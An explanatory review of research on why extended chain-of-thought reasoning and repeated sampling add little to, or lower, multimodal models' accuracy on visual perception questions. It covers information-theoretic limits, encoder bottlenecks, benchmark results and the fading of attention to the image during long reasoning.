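Many mathematics problems are easier to check than to solve. In the problem about four angles on a straight line (x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2), finding x takes some algebra, but testing an answer takes one substitution. If x is 144, the angles are 24, 36, 48 and 72 degrees, which add up to 180 as they should. If x is 168, they add up to 210. Checking the height of the third bar in the bakery chart is no easier than reading it the first time, because a checker deciding between 50 and 60 has to read the bar again.

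He and colleagues make a similar point about written solutions. A model can check a solution in one pass if each step follows easily from the input and a few earlier steps, because it can check all the steps in parallel. If the solution skips a long stretch of serial work, the model has to redo that work. If the solution gives only the final answer, checking it can be as hard as solving the problem.

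Real checkers also make mistakes, which is probably why the GSM8K verifier of Cobbe and colleagues did worse when it had too many samples to choose from. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, the checker accepts right answers making up 20% of all samples and wrong answers making up 4%, so about 83% of accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 1% of the time, that figure falls to 17%. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one passes, but doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

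The rule for choosing among samples may also have little to do with correctness. Tong and colleagues tried choosing the longest chain, or the one with the most expressions such as "alternatively", and found no consistent improvement over a single chain.

### The same divide in text-only tasks

Images are not the whole explanation, because in 2024 chain of thought did not help across most text-only tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the papers of three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, making 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

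The team then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but there was little or no gain on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, up to 95% of the total gain came from cases where the question or the response contained an equals sign. An equals sign is a rough marker of mathematics, but the result suggests that an average gain across a mixed benchmark can come almost entirely from one kind of question.

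Chain of thought did not improve overall performance on MuSiQue, even though its questions require the model to link several facts. To find out where the gains on other tasks came from, Sprague and colleagues had models turn mathematics and logic problems into formal plans, such as short Python programs. The plans were then solved by the models, either directly or step by step, or by ordinary software. On many datasets, having a plan explained only a small part of the improvement. Working through it step by step helped more, and software usually did best. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly with doing calculations and tracking their results, as expected from the serial-computation argument.

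These experiments used prompts on models from 2024 and earlier, but later work on models trained to reason finds much the same divide. *OptimalThinkingBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Aggarwal and colleagues, covers 72 domains in which thinking helps little or not at all. According to the summary in *Post-Reasoning* (2026), reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but often doesn't help with simple factual or general-knowledge questions.

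Reasoning can also lower scores on simple text tasks. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compared 12 pairs of models on sentiment analysis, each pair with one version that reasons and one that doesn't. The reasoning versions scored an average of 4.8 points lower on IMDB film reviews and 3.6 points lower on Amazon reviews. On GoEmotions, which requires much finer distinctions between emotions, turning thinking on helped in 12 of the 14 comparisons where the prompt had no worked examples.

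*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as recognising a palindrome. On four tasks, Gemma4-31B already scored close to the maximum without thinking, and it scored about the same with thinking. Thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on the palindrome task. Like perception questions, these tasks mostly require the model to read its input correctly.

Factual recall is the main exception to the 2024 pattern. A question such as where the band Oasis played its first show has no obvious intermediate steps, yet *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. The leading models it tested could recall 10% to 20% of facts only with thinking.

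*Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations. Related facts that the model writes down can lead it to the right one, and the extra tokens give it room for computation regardless of their content. The filler experiments don't rule out the second explanation, because they tested problems that need results in sequence. Filler adds parallel processing, which could still help a model search its memory. Extra compute can therefore help with questions that don't require several dependent steps, provided that the model already has the information and only needs help retrieving it.

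### Longer reasoning that lowers accuracy

More reasoning can also turn right answers into wrong ones on text-only tasks, as Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. With irrelevant numbers, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. In its reasoning, it considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and with irrelevant code its accuracy rose when the team asked for more reasoning.

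In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which are much weaker predictors. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

In one set of experiments, the team asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, it let the model decide how much to write, sampled five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer. The second method produced the largest drop, with DeepSeek R1's accuracy falling from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer on counting questions with five distractions. But a model may write more because it is already confused, so the extra length could be a result of the error rather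 than its cause.

This matters most for the logic puzzles in the study, where longer responses were clearly less accurate when the models chose the length. When the team set the amount of reasoning, the results were mixed: Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, while most of o3's changes were within the margin of error. The fruit-counting result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because its accuracy also fell when the team set the amount.

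Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose such failures, and found no similar decline on GSM8K or three other arithmetic benchmarks. All nine of their models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Later studies find that the benefit of longer reasoning has limits on ordinary problems too. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with length, then becomes unstable and falls as the output grows repetitive. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the best length depends on the model and the difficulty of the problem. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with shorter chains on easy problems and with longer chains on hard ones. The larger Qwen3-235B, run without built-in reasoning, did better with shorter responses on both.

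## Why one reading of the image limits what thinking can add

The encoder normally runs only once, before the model writes anything, so written steps and extra samples can't restore a detail that never reached the image tokens. This could explain the small gains on perception questions. How much it explains depends on how often the detail is missing from the tokens, because a model can also fail to use detail that is there.

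### The data-processing inequality

The argument rests on a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer to a question about an image, X the image, Z the image tokens and R everything the model writes, including its final answer. The encoder computes Z from X, and the language model produces R from Z and the question. The image can therefore affect the text only through the tokens, which gives a chain:

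Y → X → Z → R

For any chain of this kind, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I(Y; Z) is the mutual information between the correct answer and the tokens, which measures how much the tokens reduce uncertainty about the answer. The text R can't contain more information about the answer than the tokens do, and the tokens can't contain more than the image does. This is true whether R is one chain of thought or the outcome of a vote among a hundred. Randomness in sampling adds no information about the answer because it is unrelated to the image.

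Suppose two bakery charts differ only in the third bar, which is 50 thousand dollars in one and 52 thousand in the other, and the encoder turns both into the same tokens. The model then gives each answer with the same probability for both charts. If it answers 50 thousand on 60% of attempts, it is right 60% of the time on the first chart and at most 40% of the time on the second, so its average accuracy across the two can't exceed 50%. A longer chain of thought may change the 60%, but the two accuracies still can't add up to more than 100%.

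The limit applies only to information the model gets from those image tokens. If the text of the question gives the bakery's annual total, the model can find the third bar's value by subtracting the values of the other three bars from the total. If the model can crop the chart and encode the crop, it gets a second set of tokens, and the limit set by the first set no longer applies.

### Lost detail and unused detail

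Real encoders produce long lists of numbers, so even a small difference between two images usually changes the tokens a little. If no method could recover a detail from the tokens, it is lost, and the inequality sets a strict limit on what thinking can add. If some method could recover the detail but the language model doesn't, a longer chain of thought, a better prompt or more training might still help the model use it.

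A wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the image tokens lost the detail or the model failed to use it. One way to check is to train a small separate model, called a probe, to read the detail directly from the image tokens. If the probe succeeds, the detail was there, but if it fails, the detail may be lost or the probe may be too simple to find it.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much geometric detail is lost when an image is encoded. Encoders commonly learn by matching images with text, so the team expects them to keep what is easy to put into words, such as a cat being on a table, and to drop what is hard to describe, such as whether two line segments cross. They prove that if the projector places images with the same meaning but different geometry close together, some error must remain however long the model reasons.

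That conclusion doesn't follow from closeness alone, because a sensitive enough language model could still tell apart vectors that are close but different. Error is unavoidable only if images that need different answers produce identical vectors. The proof therefore describes what happens when detail is lost, but it doesn't establish that real models lose it. Gao and colleagues' own overview of benchmarks also includes HiddenInPlainSight, a 2025 benchmark for which they locate the main bottleneck in how the language model integrates visual information rather than in lost detail.

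Either kind of failure can cause a shared misreading, an error in reading the image that recurs across samples. All the samples use the same tokens and the same language model, so if the model tends to overlook a detail, most samples will overlook it. Voting can therefore stop helping long before accuracy reaches the strict limit.

### A worked example

Suppose a model reads 80% of charts correctly, and every sample for a given chart uses the same reading. Each sample has an independent 70% chance of reasoning correctly when the reading is right, and always gives a wrong answer when the reading is wrong. A single sample is therefore correct 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time.

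By the majority-vote formula, 15 votes raise accuracy on correctly read charts from 70% to 95%, so overall accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. More votes bring it closer to 80% but cannot push it higher, because every sample for the other 20% of charts starts from a wrong reading. A perfect checker that picked the right answer whenever one appeared would have the same 80% limit.

Now suppose the questions need no reasoning and the model reads 56% of the images correctly. Its score with one sample is the same as before, but its samples for each question all agree, so voting doesn't change the score.

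| Samples in the vote | Multi-step questions | Perception questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 63% | 56% |
| 5 | 67% | 56% |
| 15 | 76% | 56% |
| No limit | 80% | 56% |

The two sets of questions look equally hard at first, but 15 votes add 20 points on one and none on the other. The ceiling is even lower on questions that need several correct readings, such as the bakery's growth question.

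The example depends on strong assumptions, most importantly that all samples share one reading of the image. If each sample instead read the image independently and was right 56% of the time on a two-choice question, a majority vote over 15 samples would raise accuracy to 68%. Real models seem to fall in between. In tests by Sammani and colleagues, voting over ten chains beat a single chain by 2.1 points on RealWorldQA and by 3.2 and 4.1 points on the two multi-step benchmarks. These gains differ much less than those in the table.

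The example also assumes that a wrong reading never leads to a right answer, but sometimes it does. A model that reads the third bar as 52 instead of 50 will still correctly say that the fourth bar is the highest, and a model can guess correctly on a multiple-choice question. If a quarter of the misread charts still led to the right answer, the ceiling would rise from 80% to 85%.

The majority-vote formula also treats all questions as equally hard and counts only outright majorities, but these simplifications affect the middle rows of the table more than the ceiling.

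Finally, the reading in the example is fixed before the model starts to think. A chain of thought might change how well a real model uses its image tokens, which would raise or lower the ceiling.

### The Turing Eye Test

Gao and colleagues built the Turing Eye Test from pictures whose contents are easy to check by eye but hard to describe in words. It has four tasks and 490 images:

- HiddenText (150 images) has words that are visible at a distance but turn into detailed scenes when magnified.
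- 3DCaptcha (150) has characters on curved surfaces, distorted by perspective.
- ColorBlind (150) resembles the dotted plates that doctors use to test colour vision.
- ChineseLigatures (40) has several Chinese characters fused into one shape.

The 15 models tested were from 2024 and 2025 and included OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On the first attempt, every model scored zero on the first three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Seed-1.6 each got one of the 40 ligatures right.

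The team also gave each model 32 attempts and counted an image as solved if any attempt was right. This is more generous than a vote because it is equivalent to having a perfect checker pick the answer. The best result on any task was still 5%, or two ligatures out of 40. Extra samples help when a model sometimes gets the right answer, and the models almost never did on these images.

Worked examples in the prompt made little difference. With three examples, Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved 2% of the HiddenText images in 32 attempts, up from none. Gemini solved eight ligature images, up from two. Gao and colleagues call the overall improvement negligible, which is fair for three of the tasks but slightly understates the gain on the fourth.

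Near-zero scores don't reveal which part of the model is responsible. The team therefore trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the tasks and left the rest of the model unchanged. These are its scores on the first attempt:

| Part trained | HiddenText | 3DCaptcha | ColorBlind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Projector only | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
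| Vision encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| All parts | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |

The strongest evidence in the study is that retraining the encoder was enough to solve most of the images, while training the language model barely helped. Training the language model should have helped if the image tokens had contained the detail in a form it could easily learn to use. In a second experiment, which used reinforcement learning on questions that require reading text in images, training only the vision part did about as well as training the whole model.

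The result does not prove that the original encoder had lost the detail. A language model might need more training, or a different kind, to extract a faint signal. Training the language model alone raised the share of ColorBlind images solved within 32 attempts from 1.3% to 14%. The encoder may have been passing on some of the signal, or the model may have learned which answers were more likely to be correct.

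The table also counts against part of the team's theory, which says that the projector destroys geometric detail. When the team trained only the encoder and left the projector unchanged, scores reached about 90%, so the projector was passing on enough of the new detail. At least on these tasks, the problem was in the encoder.

Image size also matters, since models did better on HiddenText when given smaller versions of the same pictures. Shrinking a picture can't add information, so the words must have been in the original pixels, and the encoder was probably better at passing them on when they covered fewer patches. The ceiling therefore depends on both the encoder and the view of the image it receives, and a different view of the same picture can raise it.

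The Turing Eye Test shows that sampling is useless in at least one case, but not how common such cases are among ordinary questions. The team chose tasks that the models would fail, and most photographs and charts are much easier to read. The retrained encoders also did poorly on similar tasks in a different visual style, so they seem to have learned these particular kinds of picture rather than a general skill.

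### Estimating lengths and areas

The models in the Turing Eye Test saw almost none of the hidden content, so they had little to build on. Measuring by eye is a fairer test of extra thinking, because a rough first estimate can be improved. *Unleashing Perception-Time Scaling to Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill with a benchmark called DisTANCE, which has 300 questions, 100 each on length, perimeter and area. Every image is computer-generated and contains three to seven coloured circles, triangles and rectangles. A typical question gives the radius of a red circle as one unit and asks for the height of the whole image in those units.

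The main score gives partial credit. It checks whether an estimate is within 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the true value, and averages the five results. If the true height is 10 units and the model answers 12.5, the error is 25%, so the answer passes three of the five checks and earns 60%.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 21.5% on average. Li and colleagues compared it with five models that other teams had trained to reason at length, starting from the same base:

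| Model | Average score | Within 10% of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.5% | 8.0% |
| MM-Eureka-7B | 19.5% | 6.3% |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 21.1% | 10.0% |
| Vision-R1-7B | 22.7% | 7.7% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| NoisyRollout-7B | 27.0% | 9.0% |

Two of the five did worse than the base model, and the average gain was 1.8 points. NoisyRollout gained 5.5 points, mostly because its rough estimates became somewhat less rough. Only three more of its 300 answers were within 10% of the true value.

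These small gains are weak evidence about what large amounts of thinking could do. Li and colleagues reported answer lengths for two of the reasoning models. MM-Eureka's answers averaged 259 tokens and R1-OneVision's 322, only about 1.3 and 1.6 times the base model's average of 199. Many current models write thousands of tokens per question.

Very little of the extra text concerned the image. Perception-related tokens made up 17.6% of the base model's answers (about 35 tokens per answer), 13.5% of MM-Eureka's (about 35) and 12.4% of R1-OneVision's (about 40). The reasoning models wrote more calculation but about the same amount of measurement. Li and colleagues noticed that the models tended to state a length in a short phrase, as if they had read it off at a glance, even when the distance was long and hard to judge. On the length questions, Qwen's relative error grew with distance.

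The low scores therefore may not reflect a strict limit. They could also come from models not measuring carefully, and Li and colleagues later got far better results by training a model to measure in small steps. Differences between models were also much larger than the gains from reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 30.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 51.9%.

### Where frontier models stand in late 2026

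Most of the models in these two studies are now more than a year old. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a more recent benchmark. Its 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about video clips, cover things that people infer from a scene at a glance, such as whether a car would fit into a parking space. Answers are free text, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every point that the question's author listed.

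GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. The human score is high partly because reviewers removed any question on which they disagreed. Even so, a gap of about 40 points is very large for questions that need no specialist knowledge.

These are not pure perception questions by the team's definition, because reviewers rejected any whose answer would be obvious from a sharp close-up of the right part of the image. But when the team sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause, it attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, such as a size or the direction someone was facing. Another 41% involved things the image only implied, and just 5% were errors in reasoning from correctly perceived facts. Many of the questions therefore test perception in a broader sense, where little work remains once the viewer has understood the scene.

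The failures are also consistent. On questions that at least five models got wrong, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), published by Elorian, the AI company that built the benchmark with Scale AI, includes six examples. In each, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts.

One question is which way the wind is blowing in a picture of a striped flag against an open sky. The correct answer is towards the camera, but the answer in all nine attempts was from right to left. Another is whether the chains are carrying the load in a picture of horses pulling ploughs. The chains are taut, but they were described as slack in all nine attempts. Taking a vote would have given the wrong answer on all six questions, even across three models from different developers.

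The examples illustrate shared misreadings well, but they don't show how common such errors are, because Elorian chose them. Four of the six questions also have only two answer choices, so any two models that get one wrong will give the same answer. Agreement on the flag question is more striking because it allows many wrong answers.

Guo and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra on the questions without the images and videos. It got 6.6% right, mostly on questions with two possible answers. This is a rough estimate of how often a model can be right without reading the image, and it suggests that the worked example's assumption about wrong readings is close to correct for free-text questions like these.

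### New models, more thinking or tools

Scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense are rising quickly, and new models account for much of the rise. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% with an average of 2,888 thinking tokens per question. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 44.6% with 1,496. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6% with about 30% fewer thinking tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, used more than five times as many thinking tokens as Gemini 3.7 Flash and scored only 1.8 points higher.

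A comparison between versions can't isolate thinking, because the developers may have changed everything else about the model too. For a cleaner test, Guo and colleagues ran three models at several effort settings. They published the results for 11 types of question, and weighting these by the number of questions gives approximate overall scores:

| Model | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
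| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 46% | 48% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 44% | 45% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 40% | – | – |

More thinking barely changed Gemini's score and helped Claude only a little, but it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 10 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that explicit deliberation is not the main driver of performance and stress that accuracy on some types of question fell with more effort. For example, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at working out past events fell by 14 points between the high and extra-high settings. That category has only 50 questions, each answered once per setting, so the drop amounts to seven questions and could partly be chance. GPT-6 Astra's overall gain is less likely to be chance. The comparison also starts at medium effort, so it may miss some of what thinking adds over a direct answer.

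Giving a model more to look at can help at least as much as giving it more time to think. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher on the video questions with 500 frames than with 10. The ceiling argument predicts this gain, since the extra frames can contain details missing from the first ten.

Tools also raised scores, by between 4.9 and 20.5 points across four combinations of a model and an agent program tested on 388 of the questions. An agent program lets the model work through many steps and manipulate the images. Claude Opus 5 gained the most, rising from 30.8% to 51.3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program. But it also used about 15 times as many thinking tokens as it had averaged without tools on the full benchmark, so the gain can't be attributed to the tools alone.

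The kinds of error that became less common suggest that new views of the image accounted for part of the improvement. Across the four combinations, failures from overlooking a decisive clue fell from 154 to 110, and those from misidentifying an object or a person's role fell from 181 to 147. Failures from mistaking an overlap in the flat picture for real alignment in depth hardly changed, from 102 to 101. Zooming in can reveal a small object, but it gives no new information about how far away the object is. The highest score with tools, GPT-6 Astra's 59.3%, was still far below the human level.

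Progress has been much faster on another visual test, in which the research group Epoch AI asks models to find the mistake in a photograph of wrongly assembled IKEA furniture. The best model scored 28% in November 2025, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached about 80% in September 2026. The test has only 60 photographs, as DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率* reports, but a rise from about 17 correct answers to 48 is too large to be due to chance.

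The furniture test requires both perception and multi-step reasoning. A model has to understand the three-dimensional structure in the photograph, compare it with the assembly instructions and find the step that went wrong. It could improve by comparing more carefully, even if it reads the photograph no better.

The published scores don't separate the effects of a better model, more thinking and tools. The new model is certainly part of the explanation, because GPT-6 Astra belongs to a new generation, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning. The model also used a good deal of inference-time compute, taking a median of about three minutes per answer. It was still the fastest model tested, so its lead over current rivals probably doesn't come from thinking for longer. To measure how much the three minutes contribute, Epoch AI would have to run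 the same model on the same photographs at several effort settings, with and without tools.

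## How longer reasoning can weaken the use of the image

Details missing from the image tokens can explain why extra thinking adds little on perception questions, but not why it sometimes lowers accuracy. A model has the same image tokens whether it answers directly or writes a chain of thought first. Yet chain of thought lowered the RealWorldQA scores of 12 of the 13 open models that Sammani and colleagues tested, so some of the reasoning must have turned right answers into wrong ones.

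The usual explanation is that a model relies less on the image the more it writes. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) call this visual forgetting. The model's first sentences describe the picture and draw on the image tokens. Later sentences build on that description, so the model draws mostly on its own text. If the description contains a mistake, the later sentences build on the mistake too and may add details that fit it.

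Tian's slides on this work include a photograph of four white cats. A reasoning model listed an adult cat and three kittens, then added a fifth animal "hidden beneath, with only its black eyes visible", and answered five. When the researchers stopped its reasoning after two entries in the list, it answered four. That answer can't have come from the unfinished list, so the model either took it from the image or guessed. Without any reasoning, the model had answered six. A little reasoning may have helped and more done harm, or the count may have been unstable all along.

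### From the image to the model's own text

When a transformer writes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The total weight on the image tokens is a rough measure of how much the model is using the image. Sammani and colleagues tracked this total through chains of thought on WeMath and HallusionBench, averaging it over all layers and all attention heads (the units within a layer that each assign their own weights). The image's share peaked early, then dropped quickly, while the share going to the model's own text rose. Even the highest image share in any single head fell steadily.

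Part of this decline is arithmetic. If a model spread its attention evenly over 500 image tokens and its own text, the image would get 91% of the attention after 50 tokens of text and 50% after 500. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the image.

In a more direct test, the team let the model begin its chain on 300 random questions from each benchmark, then removed the image tokens from every layer so that it had to finish without them. Removing them early in the chain clearly lowered accuracy, but removing them after about 200 tokens of text made almost no difference. By that point the model had already taken nearly everything it was going to use from the image and stored it in its text and the corresponding internal states. Some chains had probably finished before then, so the deletion could not have affected them.

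Much of what the model takes from the image also ends up in its written reasoning. Sammani and colleagues gave the reasoning chains to another language model and asked it to answer from the text alone. In a sample of 250 questions, it was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the models that had seen the images, and it gave the same answer as they did 94.3% of the time. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because a chain usually leads up to its conclusion in plain words. But the agreement also means that a model rarely uses the image at the end to overrule what it has written.

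### Accuracy at different lengths

If the later text in a long response weakens the model's use of the image, cutting that text off should help. Sammani and colleagues repeated their experiments with the limit on each response lowered from 1,024 tokens to 300, and had the model answer from whatever it had written by then. For Qwen3-VL-4B with chain of thought, the lower limit reduced the WeMath score by 11.3 points but raised the RealWorldQA score by 0.8. Across 29 combinations of model and method, it reduced the WeMath score in 27. It raised the RealWorldQA score in 20 and reduced it in seven.

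The direction of the effect fits the explanation, but the effect on RealWorldQA is small. For the six models in this test, chain of thought had lowered the RealWorldQA score by an average of 2.2 points compared with direct answers, and the 300-token limit recovered only 0.4 of those points. Most of the loss must therefore come from the first 300 tokens, not from very long chains. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is an exception when it uses self-refinement, which produces much more text. Self-refinement lowered its RealWorldQA score by 20 points, and the lower token limit recovered 10 of them.

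Tian and colleagues stopped the reasoning at many more points. They interrupted three open models trained to reason, R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it had fallen more than 2 points below its peak by the end of the reasoning, which cancelled most of the benefit.

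The team then used GPT-5 to sort Vision-R1's errors, and it classed 55% as perception errors and 33% as logic errors. Over half of the perception errors were on questions that the model had answered correctly at some earlier stopping point. This share overstates how useful early stopping is, because the team counted an error as recoverable if any one of many interruptions produced the right answer, which will sometimes happen by luck on multiple-choice questions. When the team used a single stopping point, such as 60% of the way through, it recovered between 4.5% and 8.8% of errors. With any fixed stopping point, the model also misses some questions that it answers correctly with the full chain.

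*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they are based on. The reasoning models did worse overall on five benchmarks for hallucination, which here means describing or relying on something that is not in the image. In one example, a model counted three people when there were four.

Training changes much more than the length of a response, so the team also varied length within five of the reasoning models. It set token limits, added the word "Wait" to make a model continue, or steered the model by adding to its internal states a multiple of the average difference in those states between long and short reasoning chains. Accuracy typically rose with length and then fell on both reasoning and perception tasks, but it peaked earlier on perception.

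Steering could lower accuracy by disturbing the model's internal states, regardless of the text's length. This is less of a concern because the other two methods showed a similar pattern. The models also did worse on both kinds of task when their reasoning was left empty, so the shortest chain was not the best for these models, even on perception. They may have come to depend on reasoning during training.

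Liu and colleagues argue that a score at one reasoning length can be misleading because the best length depends on the task. They built RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions, and a measure called RH-AUC. They run a model at several lengths, plot its perception score against its reasoning score, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and take the area under the curve. Nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63. The highest was Ocean-R1-7B, which also wrote the shortest responses to perception questions, averaging 90 tokens. Models trained only with reinforcement learning tended to score higher than those first trained to imitate worked examples. However, the nine models differ in many other ways, and Liu and colleagues describe their conclusions about training data as observational.

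### Attention to the wrong part of the image

A model can also describe a picture correctly and still give the wrong answer. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, found this in most of the failures they examined on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs. They suggest that reasoning spreads the model's attention over the whole scene instead of keeping it on the part that contains the answer.

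To measure this, they divided the average attention to each image token in the relevant region by the average for the whole image. A ratio above 1 means that the model gives more attention per token to the relevant region than to the image as a whole. In tests of seven models on 1,450 questions, the ratio was higher when models answered correctly. Prompts to reason step by step lowered both the ratio and accuracy compared with direct answers, while prompts to focus on the relevant region raised both.

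These measurements come from the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. They show that a request to reason changes how the model processes the image from the outset, but not that its focus weakens as the chain grows. An effect that starts this early would help explain why the 300-token limit recovered so little of the loss on RealWorldQA.

Peng and colleagues also tried to correct the problem without retraining. Their method, VRGA, finds the attention heads that focus most narrowly on the image, uses them to locate the relevant region, and increases their attention to it while the model writes. Accuracy rose in ten of 12 comparisons (four models on three benchmarks), and the average gain across all 12 was 1.2 points. A 7.3-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one benchmark accounts for more than half of the total, and the other 11 comparisons averaged a gain of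 0.7 points.

These heads matter for reading images. Blocking their view of the image tokens cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on TextVQA from 86.9% to 40.5%, whereas blocking the same number of random heads had no effect. But this doesn't show why chain of thought does harm, because cutting off a model's main source of visual information would lower its accuracy in any case. The small gains from VRGA are more relevant, and they suggest that scattered attention explains only part of the loss.

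### Whether fading attention is the cause

Attention to the image also fades on WeMath, where chain of thought raised the scores of all 13 models, so fading attention can't be enough on its own to lower scores. It may do harm only when the model's early text is wrong or incomplete. On a geometry problem, the model can copy a few lengths and angles into its text and work from those, but its first sentences about a photograph of a busy street may leave out the detail the question depends on.

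Better evidence comes from experiments that change how a model uses the image. At four points in each reasoning chain, Tian and colleagues either showed the model the image again or inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back". Both interventions sharply increased attention to the image, and showing it again raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points. For Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, the gain averaged 1.9 points on MMStar and HallusionBench and 0.9 on two mathematics benchmarks. The second copy had a lower resolution than the first, so it probably helped the model use detail it already had rather than adding more. This is fairly good evidence that models do forget the image as they reason, and that the effect is modest.

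The same team trained models to keep using the image, with a method called VAPO. During training, short claims about the picture, such as that a bus is to the left of a motorcycle, are inserted into the model's reasoning, and the model has to judge whether each is true. Correct judgements earn a reward only if the final answer is also correct. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged the claims less accurately the later they came in the chain, until it was close to guessing. After training, it judged about 90% correctly throughout. The earlier decline is more direct evidence of weakening perception than attention weights are, although an unexpected question in the middle of a long chain could also cause errors.

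VAPO raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks to 55.9%, compared with 51.5% for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. On the six benchmarks used to test a direct reward for attention to the image, accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training, 51.8% with the attention reward and 56.0% with VAPO. Making a model attend more to the image was therefore not enough to make it use the image better.

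Compared with the same model after ordinary training, VAPO gained 5.0 points on average across six mathematics and logic benchmarks but only 3.5 across four general ones. This counts against the idea that VAPO works mainly by repairing perception, since one would then expect the larger gain where images are harder to read. However, mathematics problems also require reading figures, so the claims could help there too. Tian and colleagues do describe VAPO as particularly effective on vision-heavy tasks, but that is true in comparison with earlier models from other teams.

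*Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?* (ICML 2026) adjusts individual attention heads in InternVL and Qwen3-VL models. It identifies a group of heads in the lower layers that controls how much a model writes, and a group in the higher layers linked to reasoning and difficulty. Strengthening or weakening the first group changed the length of the output with little loss of accuracy. Changing the second group shifted the balance between perception and reasoning and improved accuracy by up to 5.3%.

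This is stronger evidence than a correlation with attention because the model, image and question stay the same. The results suggest that length matters less than the kind of processing that goes with it. However, the 5.3% is a best case, and a head that affects accuracy when researchers amplify it may not cause the errors in normal use.

Losses from longer reasoning are also far from universal. On *VisRes Bench* (2025), a visual reasoning benchmark, turning on a thinking mode helped every model tested at all three levels of difficulty, and open models were close to chance without it. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) found that chain of thought raised GPT-4o's average by only 1.1 points, and that it helped little or did harm on spotting differences, judging three-dimensional space and counting patterns. But the paper also found that larger thinking budgets produced consistent, gradual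 gains.

Sammani and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 73.6% on RealWorldQA both with and without chain of thought, and 77.8% with a more structured reasoning prompt. Most of the evidence for visual forgetting comes from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, many of them from 2025. Nobody has shown that it causes comparable losses in the leading models of late 2026.

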